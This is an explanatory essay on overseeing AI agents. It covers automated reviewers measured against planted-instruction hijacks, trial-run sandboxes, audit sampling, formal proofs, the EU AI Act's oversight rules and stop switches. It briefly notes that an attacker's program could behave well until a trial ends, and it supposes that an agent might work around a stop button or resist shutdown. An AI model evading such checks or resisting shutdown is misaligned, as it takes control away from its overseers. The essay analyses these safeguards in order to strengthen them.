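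An automated reviewer can also get credit for safety that comes from the model it watches. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but the success rate without the reviewer was only 0.09%. The benefit of review is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% in its reviewed mode.

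A command's text may not reveal its effect, so an automated reviewer that reads only the text can miss the same things a person would. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, therefore first runs each command in a restorable container with the network switched off. A language model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result or roll it back.

| Safeguard | Harm on varied tasks | Harm when a tool secretly destroys a file | Harmless versions of the same tool blocked |
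|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with a substitute model as reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Undo by the agent (YoloFS) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Trial run, then review (Caper) | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's advantage comes more from the evidence than from strictness. Without the report, the same reviewer reduced harm from hidden damage to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. A trial run adds about half a second to each allowed command. Trials can't cover actions that only work if they reach the outside world, such as sending an e-mail, and an attacker could write a program that behaves well until the trial ends. The reviewer's quality also matters, because a weaker model with the report blocked far fewer harmless tools but let through slightly more harm (33.3%, up from 25.5%).

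Some designs use the reviewer only to flag actions and leave the final decision to a person. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had flagged, which removed much of the benefit of flagging them. Blocking the action and telling the agent to find another way avoids this problem, at least when there is another way.

### Checking a sample afterwards

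Reviewing a random sample of finished actions can show how well the other safeguards are working. The reviewer has no queue or deadline, can consult an expert, and can see what an action did instead of guessing its effect from the command.

The amount of work depends on how rare the harm should be. If harmful actions occur at a rate p, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, an organisation therefore needs a clean sample of 3,000, which takes 25 hours at thirty seconds each. If the reviewers miss a share m of the harmful actions in the sample, the requirement becomes

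n = 3 / (p × (1 − m))

If reviewers have a miss rate of 10%, the audit must cover about 3,300 actions. At the 86% miss rate that Anthropic measured for its testers, it must cover about 22,000, which takes 184 hours, so a clean audit by careless reviewers is very weak evidence.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why reviewers of past events miss mistakes. Another review helps if the reviewers were merely fallible, but no number of reviewers will help if they lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure.

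### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

For some software, a proof can replace testing and inspection. Somebody states a property of the program mathematically, and an author, who may be an AI model, writes a chain of logical steps from the program to that statement. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. Nobody has to trust the author, and confident wording doesn't help a wrong proof pass. For a person overseeing a more capable model, this is much better than reading the model's arguments.

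Until recently such proofs were too expensive for most software. They took years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

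The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. At a million inputs a second, a fuzz test would take 38 billion years to try every ten-byte input. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and show, for 239 such tests, that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

This holds for single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. If the model doesn't match the real machine, the guarantee may fail. The proofs also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that never crashes but decodes every photograph with the wrong colours would still satisfy the property.

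A person therefore still has to decide whether the property is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. "It never crashes" is about as easy to specify as any property, because nearly everyone wants it. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can verify a property without first stating it, and that TLA+, a popular language for specifying systems, can't express some properties. A proof could establish that the researcher's e-mail agent writes only to approved addresses, but proving that it never sends anything unwise would require a definition of "unwise".

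A program can also be "verified" when little about its behaviour has been specified. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote solutions to small programming problems in a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement about their results, so the verifier had mostly confirmed that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement tied to a separate specification. A statement without that tie can still be meaningful, so the other proofs were not necessarily all empty.

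A tied specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification says only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns zero meets that specification. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires tied specifications, yet 11.5% of the programs it verified on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

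Experts make such mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a collection of 161 problems designed to test whether AI models can write verified programs. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the problems, although the experts who compiled the collection had accepted every one.

### Moving the human work to an earlier point

These safeguards still depend on people to correctly set the limits, choose which messages to hold, define a safe stopping state, test the automated reviewer and state the property to prove. Gilb's law applies to these tasks too, so the safeguards are an improvement only if people do this preparation better than they would have supervised the system while it ran.

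People who write a rule in advance have more time to get it right than people who review each action as it happens. At thirty seconds each, reviewing 10,000 actions takes 83 hours, and that work recurs every day. An organisation that spent 83 hours once on a rule to block harmful actions could have several people write it, try to break it and test it on old cases, without holding up the system. Correcting a flaw in the rule also improves the handling of every later action, whereas a reviewer who catches one bad command may miss the next.

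Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful and reviewers miss 10% of them, so one gets through on an average day. Now suppose the rule replaces the reviewers and has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets all ten through. The expected harm is the same, but most likely nothing gets through, and otherwise ten harmful actions get through every day until somebody notices. A separate test that finds nine in ten such flaws would cut the expected harm by 90%. It is hard to get the same reduction by adding a second reviewer who reads the same prompts.

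Flaws in a rule also persist, as Knight Capital's forgotten code did for years. At Buncefield, a missing padlock disabled the safeguard that was supposed to work without an operator. Rules need maintenance because the system around them changes, and people neglect maintenance when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Checking a sample of results afterwards is the natural remedy, since it can reveal a flawed rule that no one suspects.

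The evidence doesn't suggest that people are naturally good at the earlier tasks of writing specifications and setting rules. Half the specifications in an expert collection were arguably wrong, and most people in Yan's experiment avoided setting real rules. Doing the work earlier therefore helps mainly when an organisation uses the extra time. A rule that a user accepts in two seconds to dismiss a dialog box gets no more thought than an approval, and it stays in force much longer.

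Writing specifications may require fewer people in future. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes that people define a specification generator once for a whole type of task, so that human effort stays constant however much code the AI writes. This suits translation between programming languages, where the original program largely determines what counts as correct. It is harder to see what would define correctness for a new product or for an agent that answers letters.

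### What the rules ask of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on people who watch the system while it runs. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

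These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This modest requirement is probably not very effective. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and some of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were checking less. The article also requires a stop button that halts the system in a safe state, which is more useful because an engineer can build and test one.

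Article 14 gives no figure for the share of errors an overseer must catch. Britain's safety regulator, by contrast, expects a process plant to assume that an operator fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for offering no evidence for its claim that oversight makes AI systems governable, and note that it leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

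In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies, Ben Green argues that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm.

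This order seems right. If a benefits office can't show that its staff catch the algorithm's errors, it should assess the algorithm as if nobody were checking it. The criticism is weaker where the algorithm would be acceptable without oversight and the person is an extra precaution.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability and task completion. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

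A stop button is more dependable if the model accepts shutdown, since an agent that tries every credential it can find might also find a way around the button. But training may instil a code of conduct only partly, so designers also need a switch outside the model that works even if the model resists. Neither measure helps anyone notice when the system should be stopped.

### Why keep a person who can stop the system

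Someone who can stop a system doesn't have to watch it all day, and there are good reasons to have such a person even when automated safeguards catch more errors.

Limits and proofs cover only what somebody foresaw. A person can stop a machine without knowing what is wrong with it, as Knight Capital's staff could have done while they were still looking for the fault. A language model used as a reviewer can also flag a problem that nobody listed, which weakens the case for relying on a person. But the reviewer in auto mode was a Claude model, and two models from the same family may miss the same things. A person is more likely to fail in different cases and may have information that neither model has, such as what the user wanted.

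Courts and citizens want somebody to be accountable for a decision, and a program can't be. But responsibility often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. Holding the people who set the limits and the staffing accountable would be fairer and probably safer. They have the time and authority to prevent the next accident, while an operator may have only two seconds to react.

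People may also reasonably object to a system that no one can halt, even if it makes fewer mistakes than an official would. Letting them appeal to a person is one way to respect that objection, and Manheim and Homewood count appeals as a form of oversight after the fact. An appeal doesn't depend on a paid overseer's vigilance, because the person who was wronged reports the mistake, knows the case and has a strong reason to pay attention. It can restore a wrongly refused benefit, but it comes too late to save a deleted file, and it helps only those who find out that a decision has harmed them.
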